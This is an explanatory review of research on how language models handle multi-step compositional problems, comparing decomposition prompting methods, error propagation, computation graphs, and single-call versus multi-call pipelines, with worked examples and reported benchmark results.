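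"Faith and Fate" tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on long multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a dynamic programming problem. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 59%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from almost perfect to almost zero as the problems grew. Accuracy was also lower when a problem's graph of steps had higher average parallelism, which is the number of steps divided by the graph's depth. But bigger problems also have more steps, so this correlation does not show that branching itself lowered accuracy.

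Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems and, in a separate run, on worked solutions that spelled out the graph node by node. Both versions were nearly perfect on problems of the sizes they had trained on and failed on larger ones. A much longer training run, which cost $50,000, did not help.

Dziri and colleagues also compared the steps that models wrote with the correct graph. A local error is a wrong calculation from correct inputs, and a propagation error is a correct calculation from a wrong input. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, which they took as a sign that models can do single steps but fail to plan and combine them. A simpler explanation is that one early mistake makes every node that depends on it wrong, so a model that plans perfectly but occasionally miscalculates would produce the same pattern.

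Even when GPT-3 correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, a size it had not trained on, its written steps contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. The answer therefore did not always come from those steps.

*Faith and Fate* concludes that models of this type may be inherently limited on such tasks. The accuracies it reports are out of date because they come from models more than three years old, but its graph measures and its mathematics of how errors build up do not depend on the model.

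### Five numbers, no two adjacent

The dynamic programming problem in *Faith and Fate* gives a model a list of whole numbers and asks for the selection with the largest sum, where no two selected numbers may be neighbours. Take the list [3, 2, 5, 10, 7] and work from the right. At each number there are two options. The solver can leave it and keep the best sum from the numbers to its right, or take it, skip its neighbour, and add the best sum from the numbers after that:

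Bᵢ = max(Bᵢ₊₁, aᵢ + Bᵢ₊₂)

Here aᵢ is the number in position i, Bᵢ is the best sum from that position onwards, and anything past the end of the list counts as 0.

| Numbers considered | Leave the first | Take the first | Best sum | Number of later steps that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| 10, 7 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 5, 10, 7 | 10 | 5 + 7 = 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 2, 5, 10, 7 | 12 | 2 + 10 = 12 | 12 | 1 |
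| 3, 2, 5, 10, 7 | 12 | 3 + 12 = 15 | 15 | none |

The answer is 15, from 3, 5 and 7. Three of the results each feed two later steps, so the graph is not a chain.

A Least-to-Most decomposer could still write this list easily. Each sublist is one number longer than the one before, as in last-letter concatenation, except that the new number goes at the front. The solving prompt would need a base case and a recursive exemplar that uses two earlier answers instead of one. Unlike the café problem, this one has only one valid order.

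Some mistakes in this graph change the final answer and others don't. Suppose the model misses the option 5 + 7 and writes 10 for [5, 10, 7]. The next step still gives 12, but the last step compares 12 with 3 + 10 and gives 13 instead of 15. If the model writes 7 for [10, 7], the later steps still give 12, 12 and 15, because the larger option in each comparison never uses the wrong value.

In the original task, the model also has to say which numbers it picked. That takes a second pass from left to right. Leaving out the 3 lowers the best sum from 15 to 12, so the 3 is in the selection, and the solver continues this way through the list. The solver uses the results in reverse order and needs the 7 from the first step last, so all five results have to stay available until the end.

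### Putting a graph in a line

The same approach works for any finite computation graph without cycles. At least one step must need no other step's result, because otherwise following the arrows backwards through a finite graph would eventually lead back to a step already visited, which is a cycle. Placing that step first, removing it from the graph, and repeating the process puts every step after the steps it needs, which is called a topological order. In this order, a solver that keeps every earlier answer in its context, as in Least-to-Most prompting, has the inputs it needs at each step.

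The strong claim that a sequence cannot handle branching problems would also count against chain-of-thought prompting and Skills-in-Context, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed. A language model writes one token after another, so a solution written in a single call is a sequence too. Dziri and colleagues required their written-out graphs to be in topological order for this reason. Multiplication was one of the tasks on which Skills-in-Context remained far from perfect with ChatGPT.

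Even when a valid order exists, it can be hard to find or follow. Least-to-Most prompting needs the complete list of subproblems before any solving starts. This is fine for the five numbers, because the plan depends only on how many there are, but it is a problem for the house puzzles. The algorithm that Dziri and colleagues used always fills in the cell that currently needs the fewest clues, so each step depends on the state of the grid, and nobody could list the steps in advance without solving the puzzle. A decomposer that sees each answer before writing the next sub-query, as in Decomposed Prompting, can handle this.

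The list of subproblems can also get very long. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes n² single-digit products, before any carrying or adding, which is 9 for three-digit numbers and 25 for five-digit ones. If each product had its own call and each prompt repeated all the earlier answers, the 25 prompts would contain 300 copies of earlier answers in total. Multiplying the whole first number by one digit of the second in each subproblem would reduce the 25 subproblems to five, but each would be harder.

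A model that combines earlier results has to pick the right ones out of everything in its context. To multiply 24 by 37, it finds 4 × 7 = 28, 2 × 7 = 14, 4 × 3 = 12 and 2 × 3 = 6. The tens digit of the answer, 8, is the sum of the 2 carried from 28, the 4 from 14 and the 2 from 12. A solver with all four products in its context still has to know which digits to add. In 2022, Khot and colleagues compared the two methods and pointed out that a Least-to-Most solver has to learn which earlier answers are relevant, while in Decomposed Prompting the sub-query refers to them directly.

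### Counting steps instead of layers

The product rule applies to graphs with little change. The product includes every step the final answer depends on, regardless of the graph's shape.

Suppose a model has to join twelve letters. Adding them one at a time takes 11 joins in 11 layers. Joining them in pairs, then joining the pairs, and so on also takes 11 joins, but in only 4 layers. If each join succeeds 97% of the time, both methods are right about 72% of the time. Joining in pairs can finish sooner because joins in the same layer can run at the same time. It is more accurate only if its joins are easier.

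*Faith and Fate* has similar results for width and depth. The width result covers n separate calculations that each fail with probability ε, followed by a step that combines them perfectly. If that step never gives the same output for different inputs, the answer is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is the product rule. The full version subtracts a little for collisions, where wrong inputs give the right output, as when the cappuccinos come out at $7 and the iced teas at $5.

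For depth, suppose one calculation is applied to its own result n times. Long-run accuracy is then at most c / (c + ε), where c is the largest chance that a wrong value becomes right again by luck. The repair equation gives this limit when p is 1 − ε and r is c. Adding branches or layers therefore lowers accuracy exponentially towards a floor, which is close to zero when lucky recoveries are rare.

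Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, used the product rule to ask when splitting a problem can beat solving it directly. Suppose the model splits a problem correctly with probability φ_d, merges the pieces' answers correctly with probability φ_m, and gets piece i right with probability φᵢ. Then

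accuracy with splitting = φ_d × φ_m × φ₁ × … × φ_w

where w is the number of pieces. No factor can be larger than 1, so the product cannot be larger than any part of it. Splitting can therefore win only if φ_d × φ_m is higher than the accuracy of a direct attempt, and only if the model is also more accurate on every piece than on the whole.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues set a stronger condition on the pieces, requiring the model to be better at solving each one *directly*, even if it then splits that piece again. This does not follow, because a model might be unable to handle either a 180-word list or its 90-word halves in one go and still succeed by cutting the halves into five-word pieces.

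### Recursion, foreach and trees

In 2022, before Skills-in-Context appeared, Khot and colleagues described their method as allowing "recursion and other non-linear decomposition structures". Even the Jack Ryan program has a branching graph, because foreach sends each name to its own call. The method would also fit the five-number problem. With the 7 stored as #1 and the 10 as #2, the decomposer could request the larger of #2 and 5 + #1, and a handler would do one comparison.

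Recursion is a worse fit for this problem because a handler normally sees only its sub-query, so it cannot reuse answers from other calls on its own. If the handler for five numbers called itself on the last four and the last three, and those calls did the same, the system would make 12 calculations instead of 5. For ten numbers, it would make 143 instead of 10. To avoid solving the same sublists repeatedly, the controller would have to store each answer and reuse it. The halving scheme for reversing lists does not repeat work because its pieces never overlap.

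Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues point out that Decomposed Prompting can express a branching graph, but its decomposer needs exemplars that show the structure, and the user has to provide them for every new class of problem. This criticism is more accurate than the objection about linear sequences.

Drozdov and colleagues showed that Least-to-Most prompting can also work from a tree. They called their method for CFQ dynamic least-to-most prompting, and also tested it on COGS, a benchmark that asks for logical formulas instead of database queries. Translating each phrase separately does not work here, because the same phrase can need different translations. For example, "a art director" (the benchmark's wording) becomes a statement that somebody art-directed a particular film in one CFQ question, and a statement that a person is an art director in another.

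Several small prompts do the grammatical analysis. They find the clauses, then the noun phrases, then the verb phrases, and produce a tree. The program then turns the tree into a sequence of complete sentences of increasing complexity, such as "What was directed by M3", where M3 stands for a name. The model translates them in order, as in ordinary Least-to-Most prompting. COGS sentences can have up to 12 nested clauses, so one prompt removes the outermost clause and runs again until none are left.

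Dynamic least-to-most prompting scored 95% on CFQ, averaged over its three test splits, with an error rate about 45% lower than the previous best method's. On COGS it scored 99.2%, close to the 99.7% of the best specialized model. This is good evidence that a tree of subproblems can be solved as a sequence without much loss. The scores also depend on the method's choice of exemplars, which it matches to each sentence, using between 4 and 35 for CFQ. Drozdov and colleagues had no correct parses to compare with, so they checked the decompositions only by reading some of them.

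### Letting the model draw the graph

Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies, the method of Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues, tries to remove the need for a person to demonstrate the structure. The model either splits a problem into subproblems or replies that the problem is simple enough to solve directly. It labels each subproblem so that other subproblems can refer to its answer. For example, one task was to replace each word in a list with its length and then reverse the list. The model can write a subproblem P-1 that finds the lengths and another, P-2, that reverses {P-1}. A scheduler, which is ordinary code, runs P-1 first and copies its answer into P-2. Each subproblem can be split again, and a merging call combines the answers at each level.

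They tested the method with Llama 3 70B on lists of up to 90 words, asking it to join the letters at a given position in each word. One version used exemplars from the same task, and the other used generic exemplars from arithmetic, coding and other areas. The table shows how often each type of step succeeded with generic exemplars, and the final-answer accuracy in both versions. Each row covers 100 problems.

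| Words | Splitting | Merging | Solving a piece | Final answer, generic exemplars | Final answer, exemplars from the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 97% | 93% | 98% |
| 10 | 100% | 99% | 93% | 85% | 91% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 92% | 71% | 85% |
| 50 | 100% | 93% | 92% | 42% | 80% |
| 70 | 100% | 85% | 93% | 28% | 84% |
| 90 | 100% | 81% | 90% | 11% | 45% |

With generic exemplars, the model never split a list incorrectly, and its accuracy on single pieces barely changed beyond 10 words. Final accuracy still fell to 11%, because longer lists have more pieces and merges that can go wrong, and because merging got harder. The last merge for a 90-word list has to copy 90 letters without a mistake. This is a disadvantage of trees compared with adding one letter at a time, which is about equally hard at each step.

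The product rule fits these results fairly well. For 10 words, the method made four calls per problem, which would fit one split, two pieces and one merge. The rule predicts 0.99 × 0.93² = 86% accuracy, and the measured accuracy was 85%. For 20 words, the method made ten calls per problem, which would fit three splits, four pieces and three merges. The rule predicts 0.96³ × 0.92⁴ = 63%, and the measured accuracy was 71%. With only 100 problems, that gap could be chance, or the merging calls may have repaired some errors.

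With exemplars from the task, accuracy held up well through 70 words, then dropped to 45%. The model made about 20 calls per problem at 50 words but only about 10 at 90, so it was probably trying to solve much larger pieces directly. Its accuracy on single pieces fell to 87%.

Splitting did not help on short lists. With exemplars from the task, the method overtook a Least-to-Most baseline at list lengths between 20 and 50 words. With generic exemplars, it overtook chain-of-thought prompting between 10 and 20 words. Both baselines sampled several solutions per problem to make the amount of computation comparable. But the Least-to-Most baseline wrote each solution in a single call, adding one letter at a time, whereas the procedure Zhou and colleagues introduced uses separate solving calls. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how that procedure would do on long lists.

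The method can sometimes recover from a bad split. In one example, the model wrote a subproblem without the data needed to solve it, so both that subproblem and the one that depended on it failed. The merging call received the original problem along with the bad answers. Its prompt allowed it to fix mistakes, so it ignored those answers and solved the problem itself. This re-grounding at the merging step works only when the model can solve the whole problem in one call, which is when it least needs to split the problem. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues do not report how often such recovery happened.

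### When a rewritten question hides a branch

*Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Teng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also has the model draw the graph, but uses it to shorten the question. The model lists subquestions, answers them, and labels each one with the subquestions it depends on. A subquestion can depend only on earlier ones in the list, so the graph cannot contain a cycle, and the list is already in topological order. In the next call, the model keeps the answers to the independent subquestions as given facts and rewrites the rest as a new, self-contained question. For the café problem, the new question might be how much change is left from twenty dollars after buying drinks that cost $6, $6, $3 and $2. The process then repeats with the new question, without the earlier reasoning in the context.

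With GPT-4o-mini, Atom of Thoughts scored 83.6% on MATH, against 78.3% for chain-of-thought prompting, and 95.0% on GSM8K, against 90.9%. The largest gain was on HotpotQA, where the F1 score rose from 67.2 to 80.6.

It is less clear that the graph was responsible. Teng and colleagues also tested one version without decomposition and another that kept only the first independent subquestion and dropped the graph.

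| Version | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.6% | 95.0% |
| No decomposition | 82.9% | 94.8% |
| Decomposition without the graph | 82.7% | 94.3% |

They concluded that imperfect guidance about a problem's structure can be worse than none. That conclusion rests on differences of 0.2 points on MATH and 0.5 on GSM8K, or about two questions out of 1,000 and seven out of 1,319, which may well be noise.

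The graphs on MATH may be too small to matter much. Among the first 1,000 questions, the most common depth was 3 and the most common number of subquestions was 3 or 4. A graph with four steps and a depth of 3 is almost a line. Accuracy fell as either depth or the number of subquestions rose, but the two tend to rise together, so this does not show which one makes questions harder.

Teng and colleagues describe a failure they call the destruction of parallelism. Their example is the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?" (a genus is a group of related species). The correct answer is no, because the passage says that cypress is a kind of tree or shrub and that the genus is called Cupressus. The model split the question into two independent ones, whether Cypress is a genus and whether Ajuga is, and answered yes to both. The rewriting step changed the second subquestion to "Cypress is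 a genus, Is Ajuga a genus?"

The rewritten question covers only one of the original question's two branches. Its answer is yes whatever the truth about Cypress, so it no longer answers the original question. The model had already got the Cypress branch wrong, so the rewriting did not cause the wrong answer. But it turned that mistake into a given fact, and no later step gave the model a reason to check it.

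The opposite failure, a missing arrow in the graph, also occurs. Another question asks for the executive producer of the film that has a score by Jerry Goldsmith. The first subquestion finds four such films, and the second should look up their producers. But the second was rewritten as just "Who is the executive producer?", and the model answered Steven Spielberg instead of Ronald Shusett. Teng and colleagues say that bad decompositions are frequent in practice and that their method cannot detect or repair them.

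### Training on chains and on branches

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks by the shape of their graphs to separate branching from the other things that make long problems hard. In a single-skill chain, the model repeats one operation, such as inserting items into a list. In a multi-skill chain, it switches between operations, such as inserting and deleting. In a branch-and-merge graph, several lines of work come together.

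The branch-and-merge task was to build a segment tree, a structure that stores summaries of parts of a list. For the list [3, 2, 5, 10], a tree of sums would store 3 + 2 = 5, then 5 + 10 = 15, then 5 + 15 = 20. The last step uses the first half's sum, 5, which the model wrote before it started on the second half, whereas each step in a chain uses only the result the model has just written.

He et al. used reinforcement learning to train two versions of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One version practised only single operations, and the other practised whole tasks that combined several operations. Both trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and were tested on problems up to length 30. On single operations from the segment-tree task, every version was almost perfect, including the untrained model. On whole segment trees, the version that had practised single operations did little better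 than the untrained model, and its accuracy soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew. The version that had practised whole tasks did much better, but its accuracy also dropped sharply.

The same difference appeared on both kinds of chain, but it was largest for the segment trees. He and colleagues concluded that combining results from different branches is harder than either following a long chain or switching between operations. This ranking is less certain than the difference, because the chains used several data structures and the branching graphs used only one. Some of the extra difficulty may therefore come from segment trees rather than from branching.

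Their theoretical explanation is close to the product rule. If ε is the error rate on single operations, they prove that the chance of failing a whole task is at most C × ε, where C measures how well the single-operation training covers the situations that come up in the whole task. C is at least as large as the number of steps, and again the bound does not depend on the depth of the graph. In a branching graph, several next steps can also be possible at once. Training on single operations never includes such situations, so a perfect score on single operations does not guarantee that the model will handle them correctly.

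All of these models did the whole task in one call. In Decomposed Prompting, the controller would copy the right earlier results into each sub-query, and a handler would do only one operation, which these models did almost perfectly. The results therefore give a reason to split branching problems into separate calls, provided that the decomposer can write the correct graph, but He et al. did not test this.

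They did run a small test on tool use, in which one version of the model practised requests that need a single function call and another practised requests that need several. Practice with single calls again carried over poorly to requests that needed several, while practice with several calls worked for both. The requests came from test sets of parallel calls, which do not depend on each other's results, so the model had to cover several branches but never merge them.

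## Decomposing and solving in a single stage

The other criticism of Least-to-Most and Decomposed Prompting is that they use more than one stage. Chen and colleagues designed Skills-in-Context prompting to solve a problem in a single stage, which they wrote "could alleviate the error propagation" of multi-stage methods. They were right to say only "could", because their experiments show that the method works well but not that the single stage is the reason.

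### How Skills-in-Context prompting works

A Skills-in-Context prompt starts with a short list of basic skills, each with an instruction and a small example. It then gives exemplars, usually two, that solve complete problems and name the skill used at each step. The new question comes last, and the model writes the whole solution in one call.

For last-letter concatenation, the prompt lists two skills, putting the words into a list and finding the last letter of a word. An exemplar then works through "apple, banana":

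1. The list skill gives D = [apple, banana].
2. The last-letter skill gives "e" for apple, so the result so far is R = [e].
3. The last-letter skill gives "a" for banana, so R = [e, a].
4. The answer is "e a".

The model still decomposes the problem into one small step per word, but it does so while solving it. The prompt for CommaQA, a benchmark of questions about invented people and films, lists splitting the question as one of the skills.

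The list of skills in the prompt can be incomplete, because the model can use skills it already knows. In one solution to a MATH geometry problem, the model cited the angle bisector theorem and Heron's formula by name, although neither was in the prompt. About 24% of the skills GPT-4 used on MATH came from its own knowledge. A model can also write the list itself. On MATH, ChatGPT scored 40.6% with skills it had listed and 38.9% with skills listed by GPT-4, compared with 34.1% for the best chain-of-thought prompt tested.

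### Scores on letters, facts and numbers

Chen and colleagues report that ChatGPT got 100% of twelve-word lists right with Skills-in-Context and 72.5% with chain-of-thought prompting. Their fuller results put the chain-of-thought score at 85.0%, and they don't explain the difference. Those fuller results also include Least-to-Most prompting:

| Model | Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-Most | Skills-in-Context |
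|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 12 | 20% | 25% | 36% |
| text-davinci-003 | 12 | 31% | 80% | 98% |
| ChatGPT | 12 | 85% | 88% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 100 | 56% | 76% | 100% |

Skills-in-Context did better with two exemplars than Least-to-Most prompting with four, but the "apple, banana" exemplar suggests two explanations unrelated to the number of stages. The exemplar shows the running result after every word, so each step adds a single letter, as in Least-to-Most prompting. It also keeps the letters as separate items in a list, whereas the original Least-to-Most prompts join them into one string. Nearly all the twelve-word failures that Zhou and colleagues read involved a letter dropped or added during joining, and a list of separate letters probably makes that mistake less likely.

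Skills-in-Context also beat Decomposed Prompting on CommaQA. On the standard test, it scored 44% against 32% with LLaMA-65B, 66% against 58% with text-davinci-003, and 70% against 64% with ChatGPT. On new combinations of relations, it led by 7 to 12 points. This is the best evidence in the paper for a single stage, since Decomposed Prompting used 12 exemplars and Skills-in-Context used only two. But the two prompts differ in wording, exemplars and whether they name skills, as well as in the number of calls.

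The remaining headline result is on the dynamic programming task, which asks for the largest sum from a list with no two adjacent numbers. The exemplars had four or five numbers and the test lists had eight. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered:

| Prompt | Accuracy on lists of eight |
|---|---|
| Full Skills-in-Context prompt | 98% |
| Without the list of skills, but still naming a skill at each step | 94% |
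| With the list of skills, but without naming them in the steps | 82% |
| Chain of thought | 72% |

The paper attributes these scores to ChatGPT, but its fuller results list the same scores, 98% and 72%, for GPT-4 and give 92% and 55.5% for ChatGPT, so the ablation probably used GPT-4. Either way, naming the skill at each step mattered more than listing the skills at the start.

All four versions ran in a single call, so the ablation does not test the effect of the number of stages. Chen and colleagues named two tasks, multiplication and dynamic programming, as poorly suited to Least-to-Most and Decomposed Prompting, but the results for these tasks include no scores for either method.

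### The same mistakes in one output

Chen and colleagues also read 50 wrong answers from ChatGPT on each of four tasks where Skills-in-Context was still far from perfect: multiplication, question answering, GSM8K and MATH. The most common cause was a skill missing from the prompt, particularly one the model did not know either. On GSM8K and MATH, the model often combined skills wrongly. Mistakes in copying or merging results between steps became more common as solutions got longer.

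Copying mistakes are one of the main sources of error in Least-to-Most prompting, and here they occurred within a single output. The analysis does not measure how often an early mistake caused errors in later steps, so it cannot show whether using a single stage reduced error propagation.

A clean test would keep the skills, exemplars and model the same and change only the number of calls. One version would write the whole solution in a single call, and the other would start a new call after each step, passing in the result. Chen and colleagues did not run this comparison. The closest is the written-out control of Khot and colleagues, in which the long single-call chain made more mistakes than separate handlers.

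### What a boundary between calls changes

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. The probability of a whole output of m tokens is

P(t₁, …, tₘ | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₘ | prompt, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

If a program stops the model after the third step of a solution, then sends the original prompt and those three steps as a new call, the next token has the same probabilities as it would have had without the interruption. (Chat services add markers between turns, which can make a small difference.) Splitting the work into calls therefore matters only if the program leaves something out, adds something, or checks the text before making the next call.

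On word problems, Least-to-Most prompting loses very little information between the decomposer and the solver, so a single stage could improve on it only slightly. A single stage could improve more on Decomposed Prompting, whose handlers normally see only their sub-queries.

A wrong number can still spread within a single call. If the model writes $5 for the cappuccinos in the café problem, that number stays in the context, and every later token can depend on it. The model can still see the order and the prices, so it may notice the mistake and correct it, but a Least-to-Most solving call has the same information and may do so too.

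### Least-to-Most prompting in one pass

Zhou and colleagues used a single-pass version of their method on GSM8K with code-davinci-002. Its one exemplar is a two-step problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples. The exemplar's answer first breaks the problem into two questions, how many apples Anna has and how many they have together, then answers both. Given a new problem, the model writes its own list of questions and its answers in the same output. The chain-of-thought prompt used the same exemplar without the list of questions.

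| Steps in the solution | Merged Least-to-Most | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.53% | 76.68% |
| 3 | 68.91% | 67.29% |
| 4 | 59.73% | 59.39% |
| 5 or more | 45.23% | 39.07% |
| All problems | 62.39% | 60.87% |

Writing the questions first helped most on the longest problems, by about 6 points, and seems to have hurt slightly on the shortest. The overall gain was 1.5 points, or 20 of the 1,319 problems, which could be due to chance.

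Part of it could also come from how the program read the answers. After the model's reply, the program added "The answer is:" and sent a second request to get the final number, a step the paper describes only for the merged prompt. Khot and colleagues found that a separate call to extract the answer could raise a GSM8K score by more than 14 points, although with a different model and prompt.

The paper also tested separate prompts for decomposing and solving, with exemplars chosen from the GSM8K training set.

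| Prompts | Least-to-Most | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| One two-step exemplar, Least-to-Most in one pass | 62.39% | 60.87% |
| Several exemplars from GSM8K, Least-to-Most in separate stages | 68.01% | 68.61% |

The 5.6-point gap between merged and separate Least-to-Most prompting doesn't isolate the effect of separating the stages, because the exemplars also differed. The separate prompts had seven exemplars for decomposing and four for solving, while the merged prompt had a single easy one. Chain-of-thought prompting gained 7.7 points from better exemplars without changing the number of stages. Correcting the café exemplar alone added 5.8 points to the chain-of-thought score, about as much as the whole gap.

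With the better exemplars, chain-of-thought prompting was ahead by 0.6 points, or eight problems. Zhou and colleagues point out that most test questions needed no more steps than these exemplars showed, which left little easy-to-hard generalization to improve. They do not break down the separate prompts' results by number of steps, so it is unknown whether these prompts kept the merged prompt's lead on long problems.

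### One context or several

A cleaner comparison comes from Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They used one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four benchmarks. All the prompts with exemplars drew on the same 14 questions. They compared three ways of reasoning:

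- **Chain of thought.** The model reasons step by step in one context.
- **Subquestions in one context.** The model writes a subquestion, answers it, and continues until it has enough to answer the original question.
- **Subquestions in separate contexts.** The model writes a list of subquestions. Each one goes to a new call that cannot see the original question or the other subquestions. The model then updates the list with the answers, and a last call combines everything.

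For example, both subquestion methods split the question of whether The Shins formed before Paramore into subquestions about when each band formed (1996 and 2004). Asking these subquestions in separate contexts is close to Decomposed Prompting with a single general handler.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
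| Final answers that changed after a mistake was inserted | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Writing subquestions barely lowered accuracy, but answering them in separate contexts lowered it by about 4 points. The drop appeared on all four benchmarks and ranged from 2 to 5 points. With 1,200 questions, a 4-point gap is probably not due to chance. All three methods did better than exemplars without reasoning, which scored 79.7%.

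Some of the loss came from subquestions that lacked necessary context. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw the model write such subquestions, fail to get an answer, and sometimes ask the same thing again. The comparison cannot separate this loss from other effects of splitting, because no version included the original question in the separate calls.

Separate contexts had an advantage in faithfulness, which accuracy does not measure. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, but a model can also write plausible steps that had little to do with the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested faithfulness by having the model insert a mistake into one step of its reasoning, rewrite the remaining steps, and answer. If the answer rarely changes, the model was probably not relying on its written steps. They also cut the reasoning short at different points. In both tests,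 answers depended most on the written steps when the contexts were separate.

The suggested-answer test added a sentence saying that the user thinks a wrong choice is correct. With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy fell by 21 points, although the reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. Accuracy fell less than half as much when the subquestions were answered in separate contexts, because the calls that answered them never saw the suggestion. Hiding the original question from a call can therefore remove misleading information as well as useful information.

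Inserting mistakes also measures something close to error propagation. By this measure, Chen and colleagues were partly right, since a mistake reached the final answer more often with separate contexts than with one. But most of the increase over chain of thought came from the subquestion format, which raised the share of changed answers by 19 percentage points within a single context. Separating the contexts added only 5 more. Subquestions make each step depend clearly on earlier answers, so the model relies more on its written steps, including the wrong ones.

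This measure is indirect because the researchers chose where to put the mistakes, so it does not show how often a model makes them, and a changed answer is not always a wrong one. Chain-of-thought prompting may also have resisted the mistakes because the model could often answer without reasoning. The model scored 72.8% with no exemplars and no written steps.

### One script or five

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, found a much larger difference between using one prompt and using several. They asked six models to analyse public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The work had five steps: combine 12 yearly files, find the people who had been reappointed, calculate reappointment rates by department, fit a regression, and draw a chart.

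In one version, a single prompt described all five steps and the model wrote one Python script. In the other, the model got a prompt for each step and wrote five scripts, which ran in order. Cui and Alexander ran each combination of model, prompt type and temperature (which controls how random the output is) ten times, for 480 attempts.

More runs finished with a single prompt than with five. The difference was largest for Gemini Flash 3, which finished every run with one prompt and none with five. Its five-prompt runs all failed at the second step because the script handled file paths incorrectly. GPT-5-mini also finished noticeably fewer runs with five prompts.

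Cui and Alexander attribute this to error propagation. If the second script crashes, the third, fourth and fifth have no input and cannot run. A model writing one script can define a file name once and reuse it, but five separate scripts must use the same names and locations for the files they pass along, which serve as the interface between them.

The comparison makes separate stages look more fragile than they need to be, because nobody was allowed to fix or rerun a failed script. A crash is also easier to notice than the error in the café problem. A developer can see at once that the second script caused the crash, whereas a wrong price for the cappuccinos leads to a wrong answer stated with confidence.

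Using a single script did not prevent less visible errors. Models made different choices about sorting, missing values and which records to include, and those choices affected the regression. Both versions therefore produced varying estimates from the same data, sometimes even with identical settings. A few single-prompt runs produced results that an analyst might have called statistically significant, while the human analysis and the five-prompt runs produced none. A higher completion rate therefore does not show that a version is more accurate. The scores for agreement with the human analysis don't show this either, because they leave out the runs that failed.

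### What one call gives up

Putting everything in a single call removes the interface between stages, but one drawback is that a single prompt has to demonstrate the splitting, each kind of step and how they fit together. The model also has to identify which part applies at each point. A handler's prompt needs examples of only its own step.

Separate stages are also easier to debug. A developer can run a handler on a hundred sub-queries, measure how often it is right, and rewrite only that prompt or replace it with a program. When a single prompt covers every step, rewording the part for one skill can affect all the others, so the developer has to retest the whole prompt.

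Finally, using separate calls lets a program check each answer before later calls use it. For example, code could check that three cappuccinos at $2 each cost $6 before the next call adds up the total. In a single call, the model has normally already written the total by the time the program receives the reply.

### Models that reason without being asked

These comparisons mostly used models that wrote out their reasoning only when a prompt led them to. Newer models often break a problem into steps without being asked, so telling them to do so helps less. According to *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025), OpenAI advises developers to give its reasoning models plain prompts and says that step-by-step instructions may worsen their performance.

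Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much models reason unprompted. They asked 29 open-weight models for only the final answer. On GSM8K and MATH-500, 43% of the replies were still too long to be a bare answer, and about two thirds of those long replies contained reasoning. To get direct answers, the researchers wrote the beginning of each answer and let the model generate at most 16 more tokens.

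The measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting depends heavily on which of the two ways is used to get a direct answer. On MATH-500, Qwen4-Max, a commercial model with its reasoning mode switched off, scored 2.7 points higher with chain-of-thought prompting than when it was asked to keep its answers short, and 16.0 points higher than when its answers were cut off. Reasoning still helped a lot, but the model was already doing most of it without the chain-of-thought prompt.

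The same problem affects any new comparison between a decomposition prompt and a "direct" answer. If the model splits the problem on its own in the baseline, the gain shows only how much better the prompted split is than the model's own. The comparisons from 2022 are probably less affected, because their standard prompts used exemplars with bare answers. Ariel and colleagues found that five such exemplars cut the share of long replies on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%.

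Most studies of prompting on newer models test chain-of-thought or other structured prompts, not decomposition specifically, and their results vary by model:

- *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) found that a detailed prompt with extra constraints beat plain chain-of-thought prompting by 4 points on GPT-4o but did worse on GPT-5. The GPT-4o result comes from only 100 problems, so 4 points is four problems.
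- In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), chain-of-thought prompts and prompts that demonstrate a search algorithm helped GPT-5-Thinking on a planning task but hurt GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With these prompts, GPT-5-mini much more often declined to give a solution or asked for clarification.
- Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared older and newer models on writing Python functions. Structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5 and sometimes hurt it, but they continued to help Qwen2.5. All six models date from before 2025.

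A broader study, *What Survives the Next Model?* (Salsabil, Saha and colleagues, 2026), looked at complete systems built around language models. It compared each of 35 techniques from a 2026 software engineering conference with a single automatically written prompt on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The single prompt outperformed between 37% and 63% of the techniques. It did best on tasks such as writing and repairing code, and worse on tasks that needed feedback from running the code or knowledge of a whole project.

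This is a good reason not to build an elaborate pipeline around a weakness that the next model may not have. But the techniques ran on older models and the single prompt on a newer one, so the study does not show whether the techniques would also have helped the newer model. Salsabil and colleagues also excluded 19 papers because their inputs were extremely large, and splitting the work is most likely to help with inputs that large.

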